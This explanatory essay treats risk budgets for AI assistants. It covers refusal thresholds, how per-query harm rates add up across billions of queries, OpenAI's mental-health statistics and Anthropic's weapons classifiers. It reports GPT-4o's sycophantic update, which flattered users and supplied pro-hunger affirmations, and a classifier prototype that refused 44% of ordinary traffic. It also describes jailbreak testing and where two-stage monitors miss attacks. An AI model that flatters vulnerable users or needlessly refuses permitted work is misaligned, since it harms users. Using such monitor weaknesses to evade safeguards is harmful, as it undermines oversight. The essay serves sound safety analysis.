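# Explicit risk budgets for AI assistants with many users

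## What a risk budget is and how small rates add up

A risk budget is a limit, stated in advance, on how much harm of a given kind a system may cause over a given number of uses or a given period. Regulators have set such limits for aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. The same question of how much harm to allow applies to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they do some harm in normal operation. An assistant may tell a poisoner how to make a toxic gas, or turn away a nurse who has a good reason to ask about a lethal dose. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other, so a company accepts some rate of harmful answers and some rate of needless refusals, usually without stating either.

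### One assistant, one threshold

An assistant might use a filter that scores each request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for requests that look more dangerous, and refuse any request that scores above a threshold. Some harmless requests score as high as dangerous ones, since a chemistry student and a poisoner may type almost the same words. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a threshold of 0.8 might stop 80 of them and also refuse 1,000 harmless requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might stop 95 and refuse 20,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but with any filter whose scores overlap like this, catching more harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones.

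Each threshold gives an operating point, a setting that fixes both the harm rate and the loss of usefulness. The harm rate is the share of queries, messages or users for which a defined harmful outcome occurs. Here it is 20 per million requests at a threshold of 0.8 and 5 per million at 0.5. False refusals are harmless requests that the assistant declines. If the company plots harm against usefulness for every threshold, it gets the harm-utility tradeoff, the curve of combinations it can reach by changing the threshold. The harm rate on this curve may reach zero only where the assistant refuses everyone.

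Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a tradeoff of this kind inside models, with no separate filter. For each of eleven categories of refusal, they computed a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. Each direction was the average activation on prompts from that category minus the average on harmless prompts. They then added varying amounts of a direction while the model wrote its answer. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, whichever direction they used. Their written rule for choosing an operating point was to take the smallest amount that produced at least 90% refusals on harmful prompts while keeping false refusals under a chosen cap.

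Across 21 models whose weights anyone can download, however, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between the share of harmless prompts a model refused and the share of toxic prompts that drew unsafe content from it (*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*). On OR-Bench, a test set with many prompts that look dangerous but are not, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

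So a company with one model and one setting to adjust can reduce harm only by making the model less useful. This tradeoff does not justify harm that a better model or filter would have prevented with no loss of usefulness. A company that defends its harm rate as necessary for helpfulness should be able to show that no other system it could have deployed would have been both less harmful and more helpful.

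### Implicit and explicit budgets

Whoever sets the threshold has accepted the harm rate that comes with it. An explicit budget is a numerical limit on that rate, written down before the results come in. Without one, the budget is implicit, and outsiders can at best infer it from how the system behaves.

Much current practice falls between the two. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its assistant, Claude, to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because one way of answering reaches all of them, Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. It considers other tasks fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The company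 also does not treat unhelpfulness as automatically safe, and it accepts that Claude will sometimes do something mildly harmful in a grey area. This approach considers rates over a population of users, but it doesn't include a number for how much mild harm is too much.

The companies' published safety frameworks, which deal with far graver dangers, have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these documents and found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability or documented a process for setting it. OpenAI quantified severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but left unclear what probability of such harm it would accept.

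A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable, and a numerical limit is one type. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), setting such criteria means deciding how much risk to accept and on what basis. Some criteria contain no number. For example, a regulator may require a plant to make its risk as low as reasonably practicable, or to use the best available technology.

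The main argument for a numeric limit is that a company can set it in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a company has strong incentives to find a risk estimate acceptable once it has seen it, and that a limit chosen earlier leaves less room to do so. The paper concedes that the company then has a reason to keep the estimate itself low. It also grants that estimates for the most advanced systems are poor, because there are few past incidents to learn from, and recommends that for now such limits inform decisions but not determine them. That caution seems right for rare catastrophes, but it applies less to harms that a company can count in its own logs every week.

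### What a complete budget states

"Fewer than one in a million" is not yet a budget. Someone outside the company can check a limit only if it settles eight things:

- The harm. "Unsafe output" is too loose, since two graders will disagree about it. The definition also has to say whether a harm counts when it would have happened without the assistant, and how many scenarios share the limit. US rocket-launch rules once allowed 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and now allow 100 in a million for the three together, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites as nearly the same total.
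- Its severity. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, define risk as expected loss: the size of the harm in each possible outcome times the probability of that outcome, summed over all outcomes. Without some such weighting, a rude answer and a fatal one use up the same amount of budget.
- The denominator: per query, per harmful query, per conversation or per user.
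- The period, and if need be the territory.
- The limit itself, and whether it caps an average or the probability of a bad result.
- How anyone will measure it, including who or what grades the answers.
- Who sets it. This might be the company, a regulator, or a regulator after public consultation.
- What happens when the system exceeds it. In Banerjee and Raju's scheme a breach makes corrective action necessary. Other options are a notice to the board or the regulator, or a further round of testing.

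The meaning of a risk rate depends on its denominator. *CORA* (2026) presents a safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone on the user's behalf, with an explicit risk budget that the user sets. If the user picks α = 0.01, on average no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions should be harmful. But the formula behind this limit divides the number of harmful actions the agent carries out by the number of all actions it proposed, including those the safeguard held back. If the safeguard holds back half of the proposed actions, a rate of 1% under this formula can mean that 2% of the actions the agent performed were harmful.

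The rates that Al Hasan and Biswas report also need careful interpretation, because their harmful compliance rate is a share of toxic prompts, not of all requests. If one request in 10,000 were toxic, Llama-3-8B's 0.30% would come to three unsafe answers in ten million requests. An average can also hide greater harm to particular groups. On prompts about mental disability from another test set, Al Hasan and Biswas measured 8.99% harmful compliance for Airavata-7B, the highest figure for any group and model in their audit. The two AI judges they used agreed closely about needless refusals but differed substantially about which answers were harmful, so a budget that doesn't specify the grader leaves its limit partly undefined.

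A budget with all eight parts might read as follows. In any calendar month, no more than one in a million of the assistant's answers may recommend a drug dose that two pharmacists judge life-threatening. The company proposes the figure and the health regulator approves it. An outside auditor estimates the rate from a random sample of messages. If the rate is above the limit, the company tightens its refusal threshold within two days and publishes the result.

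### From one query to a billion

Let p be the probability that a single query leads to harm, and n the number of queries. The expected number of harms is np, whether or not the queries are independent, because expected values add.

The chance of at least one harm takes another step. A single query passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, all n pass without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p equal to one in a million:

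| Queries (n) | Expected harms (np) | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

In the middle row the average is exactly one harm, yet 37% of such runs would contain none, and others would contain two or three. When np is well below 1, it nearly equals the chance of at least one harm, but the two diverge around 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses np as a stand-in for that chance in this same million-query case, where it gives 100% instead of 63%.

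Some real queries are riskier than others, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability of failure, pᵢ. They define the aggregate risk as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). They are concerned that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day. A failure with a probability of one in a million would appear in only about one in every thousand tests of 1,000 queries.

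The bottom row is, if anything, low. TechRound reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in mid-2025. At one harm per million prompts, that would mean 2,500 harms a day and more than 900,000 a year. Usage has grown since then. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with an OpenAI executive. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. So if a company kept its harm rate per query constant, the expected harm per user would still rise by half over those six months, even with no new users.

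The choice between the two measures depends on the harm. For frequent harms of limited size, such as wrong answers about a tax deadline, the expected total is the useful measure, and a company can compare it with the cost of preventing, correcting or compensating the errors. The chance of at least one error is useless here. Over a billion queries, it is practically 100% whether the error rate is one in a million or one in ten million, though the lower rate causes a tenth of the damage.

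For catastrophes such as engineered epidemics, the budget should cap the chance of even one event over the whole period of use. An average number of events is a poor limit here, because after the first one it hardly matters how many more to expect under the same settings. Jones and colleagues also note that for high-stakes risks, even a single failure can be catastrophic. To keep the chance of any such event below 1% over a billion queries, the rate per query, p, must be no more than about one in a hundred billion. Over a year at 2.5 billion queries a day, it must be no more than about one in ninety trillion.

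Expected loss, the measure in Banerjee and Raju's definition, hides this distinction when used alone. A thousand certain harms of size 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size one million both have an expected loss of 1,000. Partly for this reason, many safety regulators set one limit for the risk to a single person and another for accidents that kill many people at once.

### When every user talks to the same model

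So far, p has been fixed and the queries have been independent, but independence is doubtful for a large assistant. Ten thousand doctors make mostly separate mistakes, while ten million people who consult one assistant all rely on the same weights, hidden instructions and filter. If an update introduces a flaw, everybody gets it on the same day. Switching to another version may not help, since Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance rates stay fairly stable across generations and sizes within a model family.

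To include this in the arithmetic, treat p itself as uncertain but common to all n queries. On a given day it has some value, high or low, and given that value the queries are independent. The expected total is n times the average of p, as before. The variance, which measures how far the total strays from that average, has two parts:

Var(total) = n·E[p(1 − p)] + n²·Var(p)

The first part is the random variation that remains even when p is known. The second comes from not knowing p, and it grows with the square of n. The typical size of the random variation shrinks relative to the total as n grows, but adding users doesn't reduce the uncertainty about p, because the same unknown p applies to everyone on the service.

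Two services can average the same number of harms per day while their daily totals vary by very different amounts. Suppose each handles a billion queries a day. In the first, each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, so the service produces about 1,000 harms a day, with a standard deviation of about 32, and nearly every day falls between 900 and 1,100. The second has a defect that appears on one day in a hundred and causes harm in one query in ten thousand; on all other days it does no harm. It also averages 1,000 harms a day, but they come as about 100,000 on each day the defect appears, and the standard deviation is close to 10,000.

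Both services have an expected 1,000 harms a day, so a budget based on expected harms doesn't distinguish between them. A cap on the chance of at least one harm in a day would favor the defective service, which is the wrong ranking for most purposes, because the steady service causes harm practically every day and the defective one on only 1% of days. The length of the period also matters. Over a 30-day month, the steady service will produce about 30,000 harms. The defective one will produce none in 74% of months and 100,000 or more in the rest, so a regulator who looked at a single month would probably find no harms. Similarly, a team that tests the defective service on only one day has a 99% chance of missing the defect, however many queries it runs.

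For harms that can arrive all at once, a budget therefore needs a limit on bad days as well as on the average. Banerjee and Raju's objective could supply the form of this limit. It requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that the risk from each part of the system stays within its budget throughout a set period, where δ is a small number chosen beforehand. For an assistant, the limit could require the daily total to stay under 5,000 on at least 999 days in 1,000. The steady service would easily meet this requirement, but the defective one would reach 5,000 or more on about ten days in 1,000.

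## ChatGPT and users in distress: small percentages of 800 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an October post about an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Even 0.1% of that total is 800,000 people.

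| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so their sum would count some people twice.

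### Users, messages and weeks

For psychosis or mania, the table lists about one user in 1,400 but only one message in 10,000. The share of users can be higher because one worrying message is enough to count a user, however many ordinary ones they send. TechRound reported 2.5 billion prompts a day for mid-2025. At that rate, 800 million users would each send about 22 messages a week. One in 10,000 of those messages is 1.75 million a week, or roughly three for each of the 560,000 people counted.

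The same division doesn't work for the suicide row, because its two percentages use different definitions. The percentage of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Under a single definition, the two percentages would be even further apart.

The number of people also depends on the period counted. If 1.2 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week. OpenAI gave only the weekly share, so nobody outside the company can tell where in this range the yearly figure lies.

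These shares all depend on software that detects rare events, which produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 99 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the other messages. It will flag about 1,100 messages, about 1,000 of them false alarms. A company that counted flags would report about 11 times the true number. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledged the same difficulty, called its shares initial estimates and warned that they might change materially.

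### How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired answers, then built test sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress. An automated grader checked the answers against the guides. On suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 gave desired answers in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the August 2025 version. The figure rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance.

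Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and the older GPT-4o. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer about severe symptoms and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The automated test showed a much larger improvement for severe symptoms, with failures falling from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain part of the gap.

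The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers, so they disagreed on roughly one in four. The automated grader gave a failing grade to about one in eleven answers on suicide. Here too, a limit on undesired answers would have to specify who or what grades them.

OpenAI estimated that undesired answers in real conversations had fallen by 65% for suicide and for severe symptoms, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it didn't give the rates themselves. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which is a big difference when more than a million people are affected each week.

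### From a failed test to a harmed person

OpenAI picked the conversations in its suicide test because they were likely to draw bad answers, and it stated that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 9% failure rate therefore can't be multiplied by the 1.2 million people to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal users a week. The rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower, though the test can't show by how much. ABC7 Bay Area reported the 9% as the share of the time that ChatGPT doesn't direct people to resources such as crisis helplines. This presented the test result as a general rate, and a failed answer may still have included a helpline number, since the grader checked several conditions.

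Even a true failure rate would not count harmed people. That calculation has four factors:

harmed people = users × share exposed × share of those given a bad answer × share of those made worse by it

Exposure means that someone in a crisis turns to the assistant, which usually did not cause the crisis. A bad answer can range from a clumsy phrase to encouragement of a suicide plan. Harm means that the person ends up worse off than they would have been after a good answer.

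OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If 1% of them received a bad answer and 1% of those came to harm as a result, 120 people a week would be harmed. If 9% received a bad answer and 10% of those came to harm, the total would be 10,800. These percentages are guesses, and the two totals differ by a factor of 90.

The last factor is the hardest to estimate, because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Courts try to determine this for one person at a time, in lawsuits like those discussed in a later section. A company can't do it for a million people a week, but it can sample conversations and have clinicians grade the answers. A workable budget would therefore limit bad answers, weighted by severity, and leave the question of how much harm they cause to separate research. It would also need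 to measure usefulness, since an assistant that ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide would give few bad answers but wouldn't help users in distress.

Small rates also add up for one person over many conversations. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of a bad answer, someone who returned for fifty conversations during a long crisis would have a 39% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

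### How an average hides the people most at risk

A company could allow only one seriously bad answer per 100,000 messages, stay within that limit, and still often fail users in distress. By OpenAI's figures, about 50 of every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts and about 10 show signs of psychosis or mania. If every bad answer were a reply to a message showing suicidal thoughts, the failure rate for those messages would be one in 50. For messages showing psychosis or mania, it could be as high as one in 10.

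Time spent with the assistant is just as uneven. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% of them spend more than three hours on it without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Even with a low average, 2% of a million teenagers would be 20,000 people, and a limit on average minutes would not protect them.

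The remedy is a separate limit for each vulnerable group (the section on conformal risk control covers the statistical guarantees for groups). Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, already tests AI products on this principle. According to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute doesn't average its scores, because strengths in some areas would then offset failures in life-or-death ones. It sets minimum scores for harms it considers extreme or irreversible. A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, so it may miss one in twenty. The institute doesn't demand perfection, since humans make mistakes too.

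### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

The institute applied this standard to ChatGPT for Teens, the settings, instructions and filters that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers recorded whether each answer named a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

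After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists had judged necessary, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. It also fell below the 95% minimum on three of the five severe harms the institute tests. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, but found that some protections worked, including its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

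A good score can depend heavily on the type of case. *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT directed the teenager to a trusted adult in 94% of crisis prompts where the danger came from another person, but rarely did so when the danger was the teenager's own attachment to ChatGPT.

The institute also tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents who have linked their account to their child's. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers posing as teenagers talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Accounts that had run hundreds of test prompts over several weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour of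 testing on these topics.

OpenAI disputed the findings, telling the institute that alerts can't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. The missing alerts on the recently linked accounts show that parents had no alerts during those first hours, but not how well OpenAI recognizes a crisis. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only afterwards.

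This objection doesn't affect the missed referrals, which occur in ChatGPT's answers whether or not a parent has linked an account. OpenAI replied to those by saying that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline displays to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). But that increase doesn't show what share of teenagers in crisis saw a hotline. Displays could rise because the safeguard improved, because more teenagers were in crisis, or because ChatGPT showed the hotline to more people who didn't need it.

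The assessment also has weaknesses. The model may have changed between the two rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new teen settings. The institute didn't calculate how often its graders agreed, which makes a score close to 95% hard to interpret. Its one-in-four figure comes from scripted prompts, so it can't be multiplied by the number of teenage users, just as OpenAI's 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. This funding hardly explains a harsh verdict on OpenAI, however.

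Applying a limit to a group also requires identifying its members. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days of use, even when the tester claimed to be 13. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict an age, and that it applies weaker extra protections in the meantime. If OpenAI measured the harm rate for teenagers only on accounts it had identified as theirs, it would leave out the teenagers it had missed.

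### A defect that reached every user at once

The previous section's flawed update, which reaches everybody on the same day, has a real counterpart. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

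OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent was already what OpenAI later measured, about 750,000 people showed such signs in a given week. For most users the flattery was a nuisance. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrate hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

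OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare the results. But some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no launch test for it. It released the new version based on the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

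OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can encourage sycophancy because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test can miss harm to a small group because it averages over all its users. Among 100,000 testers, about 150 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week, too few to noticeably change the overall score even if the new model responded badly to every one of them.

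OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a faulty personality, can block a release, as other safety risks can. The company committed to stopping a launch based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase with volunteers, more hands-on testing, and evaluations for sycophancy. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

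None of these rules sets a numerical limit. A limit on bad answers about suicide might not have stopped the April update, because a budget limits only the harms that are measured, and OpenAI wasn't measuring the trait that had changed. The testers' unease was a better warning, which is a good reason to keep a veto based on judgment alongside any numerical limit.

There are also few releases, so it is hard to learn how often one goes wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) notes that GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT by then. Five updates provide little evidence about the next one, however many messages each version handles. This is the uncertainty about a shared failure rate in the previous section's variance formula.

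### Newer figures and the missing limit

The October 2025 percentages appear to be the latest of their kind. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report, but its subject is preventing violence, not mental health. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI promised to include relevant data but didn't specify what data.

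The announcement contained one count, more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, which Constantin (2026) also reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. This figure counts the company's actions, and it could rise because more users threatened violence, detection improved or OpenAI lowered its threshold for calling the police. The same applies to the 126,597 child-safety reports to an American clearinghouse that OpenAI's *Trust &amp; transparency* lists for the first half of 2026.

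OpenAI set no limit on any of the rates in its October 2025 post, and it does not appear to have published one since. The nearest thing to a limit is Common Sense Media's 95% minimum, which OpenAI is free to ignore. The company could set its own limit with measurements it already makes. To report a 65% fall in undesired answers in real conversations, it must have estimated the rate before and after the update. It would have to publish that rate for each vulnerable group, along with the level at which it would withdraw a model.

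## Anthropic's weapons classifiers: how a refusal threshold is chosen

OpenAI measured bad answers but set no limit on them. In its research on weapons safeguards, Anthropic set numerical limits on how many ordinary conversations the safeguards may block, but not on how much harm they may let through. The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations with Claude and block some that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

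*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers began with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution (a different document from *Claude's Constitution*). For example, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Language models then wrote sample conversations for each category, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One scored the user's message. The other rescored Claude's answer after each new word or part of a word, and cut the answer off if the score passed a threshold.

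The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that an amateur weapon-maker would need detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row. A method that works reliably is therefore much more dangerous than a single leaked answer.

### A cheap check before a costly one

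*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the newer system, which has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that Claude already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights to decide whether to block the exchange.

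Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on live traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it received. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so it would have refused 500 of every million exchanges.

If a classifier that uses little compute worked alone, every false alarm would be a false refusal, so the company would have to set a high threshold and miss more attacks. When a false alarm only triggers a second check, the threshold can be low. The company can also use a better second classifier that needs more compute, because it runs on only a small part of the traffic. The system still misses any attack that the probe doesn't flag, because that attack never reaches the second stage.

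Combining the scores helps too, because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared several systems on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, after setting each system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's let fewer attacks through than either did alone, with no rise in refusals on that collection, so it improved the tradeoff between harm and refusals.

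### A limit on refusals

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put safety ahead of everything else. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a test set while meeting three caps on false refusals:

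- at most 0.5 percentage points more than without classifiers on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations;
- at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 points more than without classifiers on OR-Bench, the set of prompts that look dangerous but are not.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule to compare designs. They set the deciding classifier to refuse or flag 0.1% of WildChat, then measured how well each design resisted attack.

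Both teams therefore set a budget for lost usefulness and accepted whatever harm remained. In practice, this budget is easier to monitor than one for harm. Almost all ordinary conversations are harmless, so the share that a classifier blocks is close to its false refusal rate. A company can count blocked conversations every day, but it can't count the attacks that its classifiers missed.

But a cap on refusals doesn't show that the remaining harm is acceptable. If attackers became twice as successful, the system would still meet its 0.1% cap. A company could instead cap the share of missed attacks and use labelled examples to certify a threshold, as the next section explains. But the guarantee would cover only attacks like those in the examples.

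### What the refusal figures measure

The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so from sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them.

Cunningham and colleagues set their 0.05% against this 0.38%, which suggests a fall of almost 90%. The two figures come from different traffic, and the older classifiers covered only one of the four kinds of weapon. A fairer comparison is with the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves, which covered all four:

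| System | Computing cost | Share of live traffic refused | Refusals per billion exchanges | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 730,000 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 380,000 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 360,000 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 |
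| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 500,000 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 |

For a hypothetical service with a billion exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.38% would mean 3.8 million refusals and a rate of 0.05% would mean 500,000, a difference of 3.3 million. Compared with the rebuilt older design, the reduction would be only 230,000, or about a third.

The final system also refused more than the two before it, so part of its extra resistance to attack may come from a stricter refusal threshold. The first three designs had the same 0.1% refusal cap on WildChat, but their refusal rates on live traffic ranged from 0.036% to 0.073%, so a cap on a public test set doesn't determine how often a company's own users are refused.

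Refusals affect some of those users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false refusals on questions about chemistry. If all 500,000 refusals in the imaginary billion exchanges fell within the 1% that concern chemistry or biology, 5% of those chemistry and biology exchanges would be refused.

### Why weaknesses per attempt don't give a harm rate

The last two columns of the table show results from testers whom Anthropic paid to break the safeguards, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A method counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

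The improvement from 0.01871 to 0.00505 weaknesses per thousand attempts is less certain than it looks. At the older design's rate, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test for the later systems, raising the top reward, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers the grading criteria.

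Even with an exact rate, estimating the expected harm requires the number of attempts by real attackers. Multiplying the rate by a billion exchanges gives about 5,000 weaknesses, which is meaningless because almost none of those exchanges are attacks. Twenty people making 100 attempts each would find 0.01 weaknesses on average, and 20,000 such people would find 10. Nobody outside the attackers knows which of these figures is closer to the real one.

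Attackers can also learn from each refusal, whereas the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that every query has the same, independent chance of failure. Once a method works, an attacker can reuse and share it, so the chance of success may jump from almost nothing to near certainty for everyone who knows the method, until the company blocks it. One discovery can therefore cause many failures in a short time, like the defective update in the first section.

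Some attackers will be more skilled than the paid testers. In the two-stage system without a probe, the testers found no method that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The rate from the testers' results applies only to those testers under those rewards, and a state weapons program would have far more time and money.

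A successful attack in these tests produces text, not a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrated how much more an attacker would need with a model of a process that takes many steps, which they don't offer as an estimate. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. If an attacker needed detailed answers to ten steps, with one try at each, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6%. But a method that works for one step may work for the next, and real attackers can try again, so the true chance could be much higher.

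A count also gives every serious weakness the same weight. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, starting with those that assist cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), the scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon and how easily others could discover it.

When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Its tools include more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts offline. A risk budget for this aim could set a minimum number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak and a maximum number of hours for the company to detect and block it. Repeated tests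 could check both limits without an estimate of how many attackers exist, though the results would depend on the testers' skill.

### Putting harm first

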